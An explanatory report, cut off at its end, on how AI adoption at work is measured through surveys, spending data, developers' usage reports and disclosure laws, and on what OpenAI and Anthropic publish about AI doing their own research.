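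Free tools and employees' personal accounts lower spending-based estimates of AI use because they leave no payment in a company's records. AI bundled with other software can be missed too. Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* explains that a better method of detecting API use raised Google's measured adoption rate from between 1% and 2% to about 4%, but the new figure still leaves out many businesses that get Gemini, Google's model, at no extra cost with its office software. JPMorganChase's data on small businesses' payments for AI have the same gaps. JPMorganChase calls a business an adopter if it has ever paid for AI, and a user if it pays in a given period. A company that cancelled its only subscription last year still counts as an adopter, so the adopter rate is a poor measure of current use.

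Ramp also has a commercial interest in news of fast-growing AI bills, which is good advertising for the software it sells to track companies' spending on tokens. The index is a credible record of what Ramp's customers buy, but Ramp goes too far in presenting it as a more accurate measure of adoption by US businesses in general.

Payment data don't show how much AI developers use their own models. Anthropic, for example, doesn't have to buy Claude, so its use of the model creates no invoice for Ramp to count.

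### Use at work in 2026

AI use at work has grown since Allen's comparison. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 40% in the second quarter of 2025. Over the same period, the share using it at least a few times a week rose from 19% to 32%, and the share using it daily rose from 8% to 16%. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

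The 53% includes people who used AI three or four times in a year. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) counts only those who use it for work at least once a month, and puts the share at 45% in the summer of 2026. It also finds that 9% of workers save eight or more hours a week with AI and account for more than half of all the hours saved. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a similar adoption rate of 45.2% from the Real-Time Population Survey in May, but generative AI use accounted for only 6.3% of total work hours.

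Managers are much more likely than the typical worker to use AI. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026) estimate in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* that 71.9% of people in management occupations used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026. A manager who judges the rest of the company by their own habits will overestimate its use of AI.

### Which source answers which question

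Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of businesses that use AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use generative AI, and the executives' survey as an upper limit on access. Gallup is better for frequency of use, and Ramp for the distribution of spending. No source measures unsanctioned use well, because the employer may not know about it and the employee may prefer not to mention it.

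| Question | Best source | Recent figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many businesses use AI? | Census survey | 25.0% (two weeks to November 1, 2026) | One person answers for the whole company |
| How many workers use generative AI? | Real-Time Population Survey | 45.2% (May 2026) | Counts even occasional use |
| How often do employees use AI? | Gallup | 16% daily (August 2026) | Relies on employees' own estimates |
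| How many people work at firms that use AI? | Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% (November 2025) | About 1,000 firms and a very broad list of technologies |
| How much do businesses spend on AI? | Ramp | Median of $15.70 per employee per month among paying firms (September 2026) | Covers only Ramp's customers |
| How many employees use AI without approval? | None is reliable | From a third to three-quarters | Results depend on what "approval" means |

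## What AI developers' usage reports show and leave out

Surveys and payment records can show that a business uses AI, but little about what its employees ask AI to do. Developers can look this up in their own logs. In a usage report, a developer publishes statistics from those logs on what customers do with its models. Anthropic began its series, the Anthropic Economic Index, in February 2025 and published new editions in January, March and June 2026.

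The Index covers two main kinds of use. On Claude.ai, a person types into a chat window. The API lets a business's software send requests to Claude, which it can do thousands of times a day without anyone watching.

### From a conversation to a statistic

Suppose a bookkeeper pastes a payment reminder into Claude.ai, asks for a politer version, and then asks for a shorter one. Her conversation could reach the Index as follows:

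1. Anthropic takes a sample. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic drew 1 million conversations from Claude.ai and 1 million records from the API, all from February 5 to 12.
2. Claude, rather than an employee, reads the conversation and answers a fixed set of questions about it, such as whether it was for work and whether the user got what she wanted.
3. The answers leave out identifying details, such as the client's name. Anthropic built a tool for this, originally called Clio, that turns conversations into general descriptions and groups similar ones together.
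4. Claude matches the conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the tasks they involve, and labels how the user worked with the model.
5. The tool counts the labels and drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026).

Anthropic uses five labels for how people work with Claude. "Directive" conversations, in which the user hands over a task, and "feedback loops" count as automation. "Task iteration", "validation" and "learning" count as augmentation, in which Claude complements the user's own work. In the June edition, Anthropic illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks for an edit to an email and then for a more casual version. The bookkeeper's conversation would probably count as automation too, even though she read both drafts.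 A slightly different reading would make it task iteration, and so augmentation. The two categories are close to equal in size on Claude.ai, so how borderline cases like hers are classified can determine which is larger.

Nobody reads the underlying conversations, which protects users but makes wrong labels hard to find. Anthropic's guidance for outside researchers warns that when a question requires an answer for every conversation, Claude will give one even if the text offers no basis for it. The Index runs a similar risk when it matches personal chats to occupational tasks. Axios reported that the first edition kept only conversations about work. In February 2026, 42% of Claude.ai conversations were personal and another 12% were coursework, but the main task statistics include both.

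The Anthropic Economic Index values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. The average value of a task on Claude.ai fell from $49.30 to $47.90, which Anthropic attributes mostly to more simple questions, such as those about sports results, and to coders moving to the API. Looking up a sports result usually isn't part of a job, so the dollar figure is a poor guide to the value of the work people do with Claude.

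### What the 2026 editions found

The January edition of the *Anthropic Economic Index report* used 1 million consumer conversations and 1 million API calls from November 2025, according to iAfrica. It identifies more than 3,000 work tasks on Claude.ai, but the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. Fixing software errors alone accounted for 6% of conversations and about 10% of API records. Computing and mathematical tasks, mostly coding, made up a third of Claude.ai use and nearly half of API use. Office and administrative tasks had grown to 13% of API use, which suggests that businesses were connecting Claude to routine work such as sorting email and processing documents.

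| Share of sampled records | August 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten most common tasks, Claude.ai | 23% | 24% | 19% |
| Ten most common tasks, API | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| Augmentation, Claude.ai | 47% | 52% | 53% |
| Automation, Claude.ai | 49% | 45% | 44% |

Chat use became more varied between November and February. Anthropic attributes this to coding moving to the API, some students being on winter break, and many new customers using Claude more casually. API use remained concentrated. But concentration also depends on how finely the list of tasks divides the work, and the list changed. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), an unofficial summary, cites a footnote that the March edition used the 2019 occupational codes, whereas earlier editions used the 2010 codes. Some of the smaller shifts between editions may come from this change.

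One result from March is that 49% of jobs have had at least a quarter of their tasks performed with Claude. A task counts once it has appeared often enough in the data, and the measure is cumulative, so it is unlikely to fall. This doesn't mean that half of all workers have handed a quarter of their work to AI.

For the June edition, Anthropic replaced the one-week samples with continuous sampling of a small share of each day's conversations. The main text doesn't give the number of conversations. A new classifier records what Claude produced, and it found some output in 93% of conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer office tasks. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). The daily data also provide rough evidence that the topic labels are reasonably accurate. Tax questions were eight times as common on April 14,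 the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, and dropped sharply on April 16.

Anthropic also linked the usage of about 9,700 customers to their survey answers. Managers made up 23% of these respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Managers apparently use Claude mostly for other tasks, such as writing or analysis. The Index therefore shows which tasks people use Claude for, but is much weaker evidence of who they are.

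The reports come out fairly quickly. The January edition appeared about two months after its sample, and the March edition about six weeks after.

### Did businesses automate less?

Anthropic's first usage report with API data, from September 2025, classified 77% of API use as automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai (Anthropic, 2025). In March 2026, Anthropic reported that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data. The main text of that report cites an appendix chart but doesn't explain the drop.

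Taken at face value, businesses had begun to supervise Claude more closely. But the kind of traffic had changed too. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had grown to a large share of the sampled API records, and it breaks a coding job into many small requests, each of which the Index labels separately. A change in the mix can lower the rate on its own. Imagine 100 API records, 77 of them automated. Coding then adds another 100, of which the classifier labels 50 as automated. The overall rate drops to 63.5%, although none of the original customers has changed anything:

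(77 + 50) ÷ 200 = 0.635

Anthropic describes the rise in augmentation in API traffic as slight and the fall in automation as sharp. If both descriptions are accurate, most of the records that left the automation category must have ended up with neither label, as you would expect if the classifier had trouble with fragments of coding sessions.

Evidence from June also supports this. For nearly every kind of output, people gave Claude more autonomy in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. It seems unlikely that the spread of a tool people supervise less made businesses' use of Claude less automated. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, also attributes the fall to how workflows are classified, though it doesn't show how.

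A change in classification or in the mix of traffic is therefore the more likely explanation, but some customers may have added more human review. Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing the API automation rate with and without Claude Code. Publishing total traffic would also help, because the Index gives only shares, and the number of automated requests could have grown while their share shrank. However, two plainly automated uses, sales outreach and automated trading, at least doubled their shares of API traffic between November and February.

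### What an API request doesn't reveal

An insurance company's software might send Claude a description of a damaged car and ask whether the damage looks minor, moderate or severe. Anthropic can see the request and the one-word answer, but not what the software does with that answer. The software might use it to choose which employee looks at the claim first, or to set the payment without anyone looking at the claim at all. In both cases the Index would probably record a directive request for an insurance task.

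The automation label means something different for API requests than for chats. Chat records include the user's replies, but an API request often contains none because anyone who reviews the result does so in the customer's own software. The API automation rate may therefore include a good deal of supervised work. It also may not reflect how important each request is, since a thousand product descriptions count a thousand times as much as one loan decision.

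*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that IBM and Writer, which sell models mainly to businesses, disclose that they also lack information from customers about how intensively the customers use the models and for what.

### Who is missing from the data

The API sample covers only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so the Index leaves out those that many companies send through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. Large companies often prefer to buy software from a cloud provider they already use, so the missing customers probably include some of the biggest users. Business customers can also arrange for Anthropic not to store their requests, which keeps those requests out of later samples. Banks, hospitals and others with confidential data have the most reason to ask for this.

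The Index deliberately doesn't name customers. Anthropic treats linking a recognizable organization to a non-public activity as a harm its privacy rules should prevent. The Index also doesn't sort customers by industry. O*NET tasks belong to occupations, and a task such as answering billing questions could come from a hospital, a phone company or a bank.

Neither the March nor the June report gives a separate figure for Anthropic's staff. If the sample includes their coding sessions, readers can't tell them apart from customers' sessions. If it doesn't, it leaves out one of the heaviest users of Claude. Anthropic publishes figures on its staff's use elsewhere, in a different form.

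Minimum group sizes also remove rare uses. A handful of customers who let Claude approve medical treatments would greatly interest the public, but they could easily fall below the minimum. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users substantially in future outside studies, which will improve privacy but reduce detail.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's main study of its customers, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), covers consumer accounts and leaves out minors and the accounts that businesses buy for their staff. Even with minors excluded, adults aged 18 to 25 sent nearly half of the 2.6 billion daily messages, according to Harvard Gazette (2025). It also reports that about 10% of the world's adults were using ChatGPT by July 2025.

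The share of ChatGPT messages that a classifier labeled as probably unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in a year. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance, such as personal advice and tutoring, at around 29% of interactions. Programming made up about 4% of ChatGPT messages, compared with roughly a third of conversations on Claude.ai. OpenAI and Anthropic attract different customers, so neither company's report represents AI use in general.

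The definitions differ too. Anthropic sorts whole conversations into three categories (work, personal and coursework). A student's essay is coursework in Anthropic's data but would normally count as non-work in OpenAI's. OpenAI counts messages, so its method also gives more weight to long exchanges.

Microsoft has published two studies of Copilot, its AI assistant. *It's About Time* (2025) analyzes 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025 and excludes business and school accounts. It sorts conversations by topic, with "work and career" as one of many, so it doesn't give a clean measure of use at work. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 200,000 American conversations from 2024. Microsoft's researchers used O*NET, as Anthropic did, but they classified the user's goal separately from what the AI did. When someone asks how to print a document,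 the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI is teaching. Anthropic's single task label doesn't record this difference, which matters for judging whose work the AI is doing.

Anthropic releases tables of aggregated results with its reports. OpenAI published the instructions for its classifiers and tested them on public conversations, and Microsoft released scores for each occupation. For privacy reasons, none of these studies came with the users' conversations, so outsiders can redo the arithmetic but can't check whether a given conversation was labeled correctly. Anthropic's reports also include API traffic, whereas the OpenAI and Microsoft studies described here are about consumers.

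### Behavior, as selected by the company

Logs capture details that survey respondents would not remember, such as how many times they asked for a revision or at what hour they worked. But logs and surveys can give different results without either being wrong. Respondents to Anthropic's survey said that AI could do a larger share of their work than the logs show Claude doing in their occupations. Anthropic suggests that this is partly because not everyone does every task in an occupation, and partly because the survey reaches people who use AI more. Some respondents may also have had other companies' models in mind, and use of those models would not appear in Anthropic's logs.

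More seriously, the developer runs the classifier as well as choosing what to publish. "There is no independent source to corroborate it," the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told Guo in *We still don't know how people are really using AI*. Anthropic has an interest in showing that people learn from Claude and work alongside it instead of being replaced by it.

Still, the company has published results that don't fit this picture. In its August 2025 data, automation overtook augmentation on Claude.ai. In March 2026 it reported evidence against its earlier suggestion that experienced users would automate more. People who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to refine work with it. Their conversations were also 3 to 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, depending on what the analysis adjusts for. However, Claude judged the success, and the data didn't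 include people who had already stopped using it.

These examples make deliberate distortion less likely. Omissions are harder to rule out, because a reader cannot know which tables Anthropic prepared but left out.

### Access for outside researchers

Proposals to open up usage data are older than the Index. *Grounding AI Policy* (2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, recommends that AI companies let users donate their conversations to researchers, include usage in their transparency reports, and test larger data-sharing programs. Donations would bypass the company's choice of what to publish, but people who donate may not be typical, and employees can't normally give away their employer's confidential documents. Reuel's project, the AI Observatory, collects and analyzes real conversations with several AI systems on a public platform. Such public collections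 tend to contain more casual use than companies' records.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and METR, designed their own studies of its usage data. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May. Anthropic (2026) believes these are the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, and the researchers were free to publish unwelcome findings.

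The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks, those that affect others or are hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, however, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. These results rely on Claude's estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI, which correlated with developers' actual times in a previous study.

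The researchers wrote questions, Anthropic ran them, and the researchers received only the totals, never the conversations. Anthropic had the final say over which data to share, and it removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations in each study, mostly to avoid publicizing ways around its safeguards. It also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading descriptions. The researchers had tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but those chats were more casual than Claude's real traffic, and some questions that worked in the test failed on the real data. This is a good reason to treat the Stanford result with caution, since a small change in the definition of "consequential" could change it substantially.

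The pilot's bigger limitation for studying business use is that it included no data from Anthropic's Team, Enterprise or API customers, only from people on free and individual paid plans. Some people on those plans use Claude for work, but only Anthropic's analysts can still study how it is used in the systems that companies build into their own products.

Outside groups have also begun to grade companies on what they disclose. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, reviewed more than 150 documents to track the progress of 13 developers, and sharing usage information is one of its four criteria, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Researchers at Stanford and other universities produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, whose December 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Five of these concern usage data, including how much people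 use the model, what they use it for and where.

| Company | Score on usage data |
|---|---|
| Writer | 100% |
| IBM | 80% |
| Anthropic | 60% |
| OpenAI, Amazon, AI21 Labs, Midjourney | 20% |
| Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | 0% |

The average score was about 25%, among the lowest for any topic. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area but add that no company gives detailed statistics on the amount of use. A high score reflects how open a company is, not how much it knows about use, since Writer and IBM are the companies that admit to knowing little about what their customers do. The scores also predate the 2026 editions of Anthropic's reports and its pilot with outside researchers.

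Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Microsoft has no score because it declined to take part. Anthropic didn't submit a report either, so the Stanford team compiled the company's initial report from public sources.

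## What employers must disclose about their use of AI

A disclosure law can require a particular employer to report its own use of AI, while developers' usage reports don't name customers and the Census Bureau keeps each firm's answers confidential. One of the most direct attempts to require this in the United States is a question on New York State's layoff notices.

### New York's checkbox

New York's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires private businesses with at least 50 full-time employees in the state to give 90 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), a layoff qualifies if it affects at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the staff at a site, or at least 250 regardless of their share of the staff.

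In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul told the state's Department of Labor to collect more data from employers' layoff notices, and in March the department added a checkbox to the form. According to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026), employers use the checkbox to report whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Those who tick it must name the technology.

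None of the more than 160 companies that had filed notices by February 2026 had done so, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). They included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which had all publicly discussed adopting AI tools. National Law Review gave the same figures in May. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no such notices on December 3, but only for "the year since" the change, so the claim may not cover recent filings.

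Amazon had explained its cuts to staff in a memo, quoted in California Insider's *Block Laying Off 4,000 Staff Members Due to AI, Says Jack Dorsey*, that called AI the most transformative technology since the internet and said the restructuring would free up money and talent for the company's biggest bets, especially AI. But a company that cuts jobs to pay for AI isn't necessarily using AI to do those jobs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also told investors in October 2025 that AI was not really driving that month's cuts, at least not yet. Amazon could therefore have left the box empty in good faith.

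Other employers blame AI openly, as Jack Dorsey did when his payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts such announcements. In 2025, employers cited AI for 54,836 of the more than 1.2 million job cuts they announced, or about 4.5%. If the New York filers had cited AI at the same rate, about seven of them would have ticked the box:

160 × 0.045 ≈ 7

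This is a rough guide, because Challenger counts jobs while New York counts companies, and a few huge announcements can dominate the national total. Still, zero looks too low, though perhaps only by a handful of notices. Zero would be much harder to explain at the 2026 rate. Giella reports that employers had attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI by the end of November, 21% of the total.

The national count is probably too high, however. Fortune (2026) cites a January report by the research firm Oxford Economics, which found that many layoffs that chief executives attributed to AI resulted from past overhiring. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) also questions employers' explanations. Investors may prefer to hear that a company is modernizing than that it hired too many people, but citing AI on a government form mostly brings unwelcome attention.

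### Costs, causes and enforcement

An employer gains nothing by ticking the box that attributes a layoff to AI. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company Onwards HR sells software for managing layoffs, warns of "real reputational risk" in doing so in the company's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). In Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025), a lawyer suggests that asking employers about AI could also put public pressure on them to retrain workers instead of dismissing them. That would benefit workers, but it gives employers another reason to choose a different explanation.

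Even an employer who wants to answer truthfully may not know how. Suppose an insurer installs software that processes simple claims, loses a major client the following month, and lays off 30 of its 80 claims clerks. The software may have let the insurer manage with 50 clerks, but it might have kept all 80 if the client had stayed. National Law Review notes that employers may wonder whether the form means a contributing factor or the sole cause. The word "contributed" suggests a contributing factor, but the state hasn't defined AI for this purpose. Labor Commissioner Roberta Reardon acknowledged before the change that defining an AI-related layoff would be difficult.

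Lawyers disagree on whether employers must answer the checkbox question about AI. Gutstein and Uddin call it mandatory, while National Law Review notes that the legislature never amended the WARN Act to include the question, which leaves its status unclear. An employer that fails to file a notice faces a civil penalty of $500 a day and may owe up to 60 days of back pay and benefits, but it is doubtful that these penalties apply to an employer that files the notice and leaves the checkbox blank.

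The Department of Labor can check employers' answers. Its staff often contact employers who file notices and sometimes audit them, and one lawyer told Bloomberg Law that staff could interview the affected workers. This might deter an employer from hiding an obvious case, but the count was still zero after a year, so any such checks had not led to a corrected answer.

The form also doesn't cover small layoffs or jobs that disappear without a layoff. In July 2026, a nurses' union said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had replaced 12 nurses with AI, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). On its own, a layoff of that size is below the threshold of 25. An employer that stops replacing people who leave doesn't file a notice. For the layoffs it does cover, the notice has an advantage over other sources because it names the employer and arrives before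 the jobs end.

### Broader reporting laws

In June 2026, New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would cover businesses with more than 50 employees and all publicly traded companies that do business in the state. The bill's text, *An Act to amend the labor law* (New York State Senate, 2026), would require them to estimate each year how many employees they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. They would also have to describe how people oversee their use of AI, what they use it for, and how often. Adoption surveys leave the last two questions open.

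The public would see only totals by sector, region and business size. The first reports would be due on March 1, 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*, and the state would have another 120 days to publish its summary. The public might therefore not learn about a layoff from January 2026 until the end of June 2027, almost 18 months later. A business that failed to report would face a fine of up to $500 a day, which the state would waive or reduce if the business complied within 90 days of a warning. The bill sets no separate penalty for a poor estimate.

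The Business Council of New York State's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* opposes the bill and calls the annual report "intensive". In late August the sponsors were still urging Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Giella's December overview of state rules lists only the checkbox for New York. A separate New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would make individual employers disclose more. They would have to describe the tasks they are automating and name the AI system's supplier, with penalties of up to $10,000 a day for willful violations.

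Two other states have changed their laws. Giella reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 2026 requires layoff notices to address whether the cuts are connected to AI. California's version takes effect in July 2027 and includes quarterly statewide summaries. Because California wrote the disclosure into its statute, employers there will have less reason to treat it as optional. But the state did not change its coverage thresholds or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, so employers there won't have to disclose small layoffs either.

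US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in 2025. Their bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter to the US Department of Labor, which would compile a public report. Members of both parties introduced a House version in June 2026. Neither bill had become law by December 3, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes one first. A federal requirement would make differences between states harder to explain away, but employers would still have to decide which job losses to attribute to AI.

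### What companies tell investors

Securities law gives publicly traded companies a different reason to disclose. Their annual reports must describe the main risks to the business and anything else that is material. Under a test the US Supreme Court set out in 1976, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A bank whose profits depend on an AI lending model may have to discuss the model. The same bank could use AI to screen every job applicant without mentioning it, because this hardly affects the value of its shares. Filings reveal more when a company's business is AI, as Anthropic's is.

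The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. Actual use is very unlikely to have grown sixfold in two years, and *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found deep use at only 21% of companies. A company can reasonably warn about AI it doesn't use because, for example, a rival might use it better or criminals might use it for fraud. Lawyers also borrow wording from other companies' filings, and adding a paragraph about AI costs much less than defending a lawsuit over an omitted risk. The counts therefore show how many companies consider AI worth mentioning, but they are weak evidence of how many use it.

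The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces these rules, has pursued companies that exaggerate their AI use. In March 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about how they used AI. In January 2025, the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated human order-taking, but according to the SEC the vast majority of orders needed human help.

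In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the SEC's main antifraud rule over pure silence. They can sue over an omission only if it made a statement misleading. An employer that never discusses its AI systems therefore faces little risk under this rule, even if it uses them heavily.

### Notices to applicants and public registers

Some laws require disclosure to the people an AI system affects. The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Employers who use it ("deployers" in the Act) must tell applicants that a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. They must also inform affected employees and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

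The Act also creates a public database of high-risk systems. The company that supplies a screening product must register it, along with its purpose and the countries where it is on sale. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but private employers don't have to. The high-risk rules were originally due to start on August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind. Until then, applicants must rely mainly on data protection law, which already requires employers to disclose significant decisions made without human involvement.

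US federal agencies, except the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, must publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. For 2024, 37 agencies listed more than 1,700 uses. Each entry describes a use and names the agency responsible. No public source gives this much detail about private employers in general.

New York City has a narrower rule for private employers. Local Law 144 of 2021 regulates automated hiring tools to combat discrimination, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates before using the tool.

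Imagine a publicly traded bank with offices in New York City and Frankfurt that ranks job applications with AI.

| Rule | What it would reveal about the bank's screening | Who would learn it |
|---|---|---|
| New York State layoff notice | Nothing, unless the tool contributed to a mass layoff of recruiters | The state, affected staff and the public |
| Securities filings | Probably nothing beyond a general warning about AI | Anyone |
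| New York City's Local Law 144 | That the bank uses a screening tool, and how the tool's results differ by sex and race | Candidates and visitors to the bank's website |
| EU AI Act, duties on deployers | That AI helps decide on applications in Frankfurt | Applicants there, from December 2027 |
| EU database | Which screening products are on the market, but not which one the bank uses | Anyone, from December 2027 |
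| US federal inventories | Nothing, because the bank isn't a federal agency | Nobody |

On paper, Local Law 144 requires the most disclosure, but it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found bias audits from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. When an employer has posted neither, a job applicant can't tell from its website whether it doesn't use such tools, has concluded that the law doesn't apply to it, or is ignoring the law.

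## What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about AI doing their research

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published figures on how much AI contributes to their research. They did so without being asked, while hardly any employer had volunteered such information on a layoff notice. Both companies used parts of a list of research tasks that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, had released in June.

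### A list of research tasks

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks, often using O*NET. Its descriptions are too broad for AI research. The closest occupation is "computer and information research scientists", and the first task listed for it, analyzing problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list of more than sixty narrower tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running and monitoring systems, analyzing results, and communicating findings.

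Epoch AI also gave each task an automation level, according to how much it thought current AI automates the task:

| Level | Role of AI |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives the work and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close human direction |
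| 4 | Leads: completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous: works from start to finish with little or no human involvement |

Epoch AI calls these ratings quite subjective. The list also describes how people do research today, and AI systems might not need some of the steps, such as writing memos for colleagues. They might even make progress in ways the list leaves out. In that case, the share of listed tasks that AI performs would be a poor guide to how close a developer is to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which do the same in turn.

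Chan and colleagues raise a related problem. AI could automate most research tasks while one human activity, such as setting the overall direction, still slows the whole process. Automating that activity might dramatically speed up progress but barely change the share of tasks automated.

### Code written by Claude

Anthropic had started with a measure that is easier to count, the share of its code written by Claude. In its June 2026 essay on AI building itself, the company reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In an October 2026 securities filing, it put Claude's share of its code contributions at over 90%. Investors can sue over false statements in a filing, so Anthropic had good reason to be careful with that number.

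The two percentages may not measure the same thing. The June figure covered only lines in production code that Anthropic could attribute to Claude. The company's leaders had already estimated 90% or more when they included scripts and experimental code, so part of the apparent rise over the summer could come from a broader count. Other software had generated some of the remaining 20% in June, so people wrote less than 20% by hand.

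Anthropic also reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 employees on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Claude Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

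The essay includes a test of research judgment, which is harder to measure than coding:

1. Anthropic found 129 moments in real work sessions, from January to March 2026, when a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track.
2. It showed various Claude models only the work before the detour and asked what they would do next.
3. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step.

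The best model from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%. But Anthropic had picked these moments because the researcher's choice left room for improvement. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If a working day were a mixture of these two kinds of moment, Mythos Preview would beat the researcher overall only if more than about two-thirds of them were detours:

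0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.50

Few researchers can be wrong that often, so the result is better evidence that the models are improving than that they have better judgment than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic presents it as a way to compare models over time.

Anthropic's most striking example is an AI safety experiment that tested whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered roughly 23% of the performance lost by relying on the weak supervisor. A team of Claude agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, recovered 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. In a note on measuring AI's research ability, METR (2026)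 warns that reports of this kind are hard to generalize from because they are biased toward successes.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post dated September 6, announced that the company had met its goal, set the previous fall, of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no minimum success rate and no limit on how much help the system may need. OpenAI also did the measuring, so outsiders can hardly dispute the claim. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

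The most quoted figure in the post is that in mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. OpenAI adds up the time its coding agents run and converts it into eight-hour days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, 3.1 agent-workdays equal 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, including the time of subagents, which an agent starts to divide up a task.

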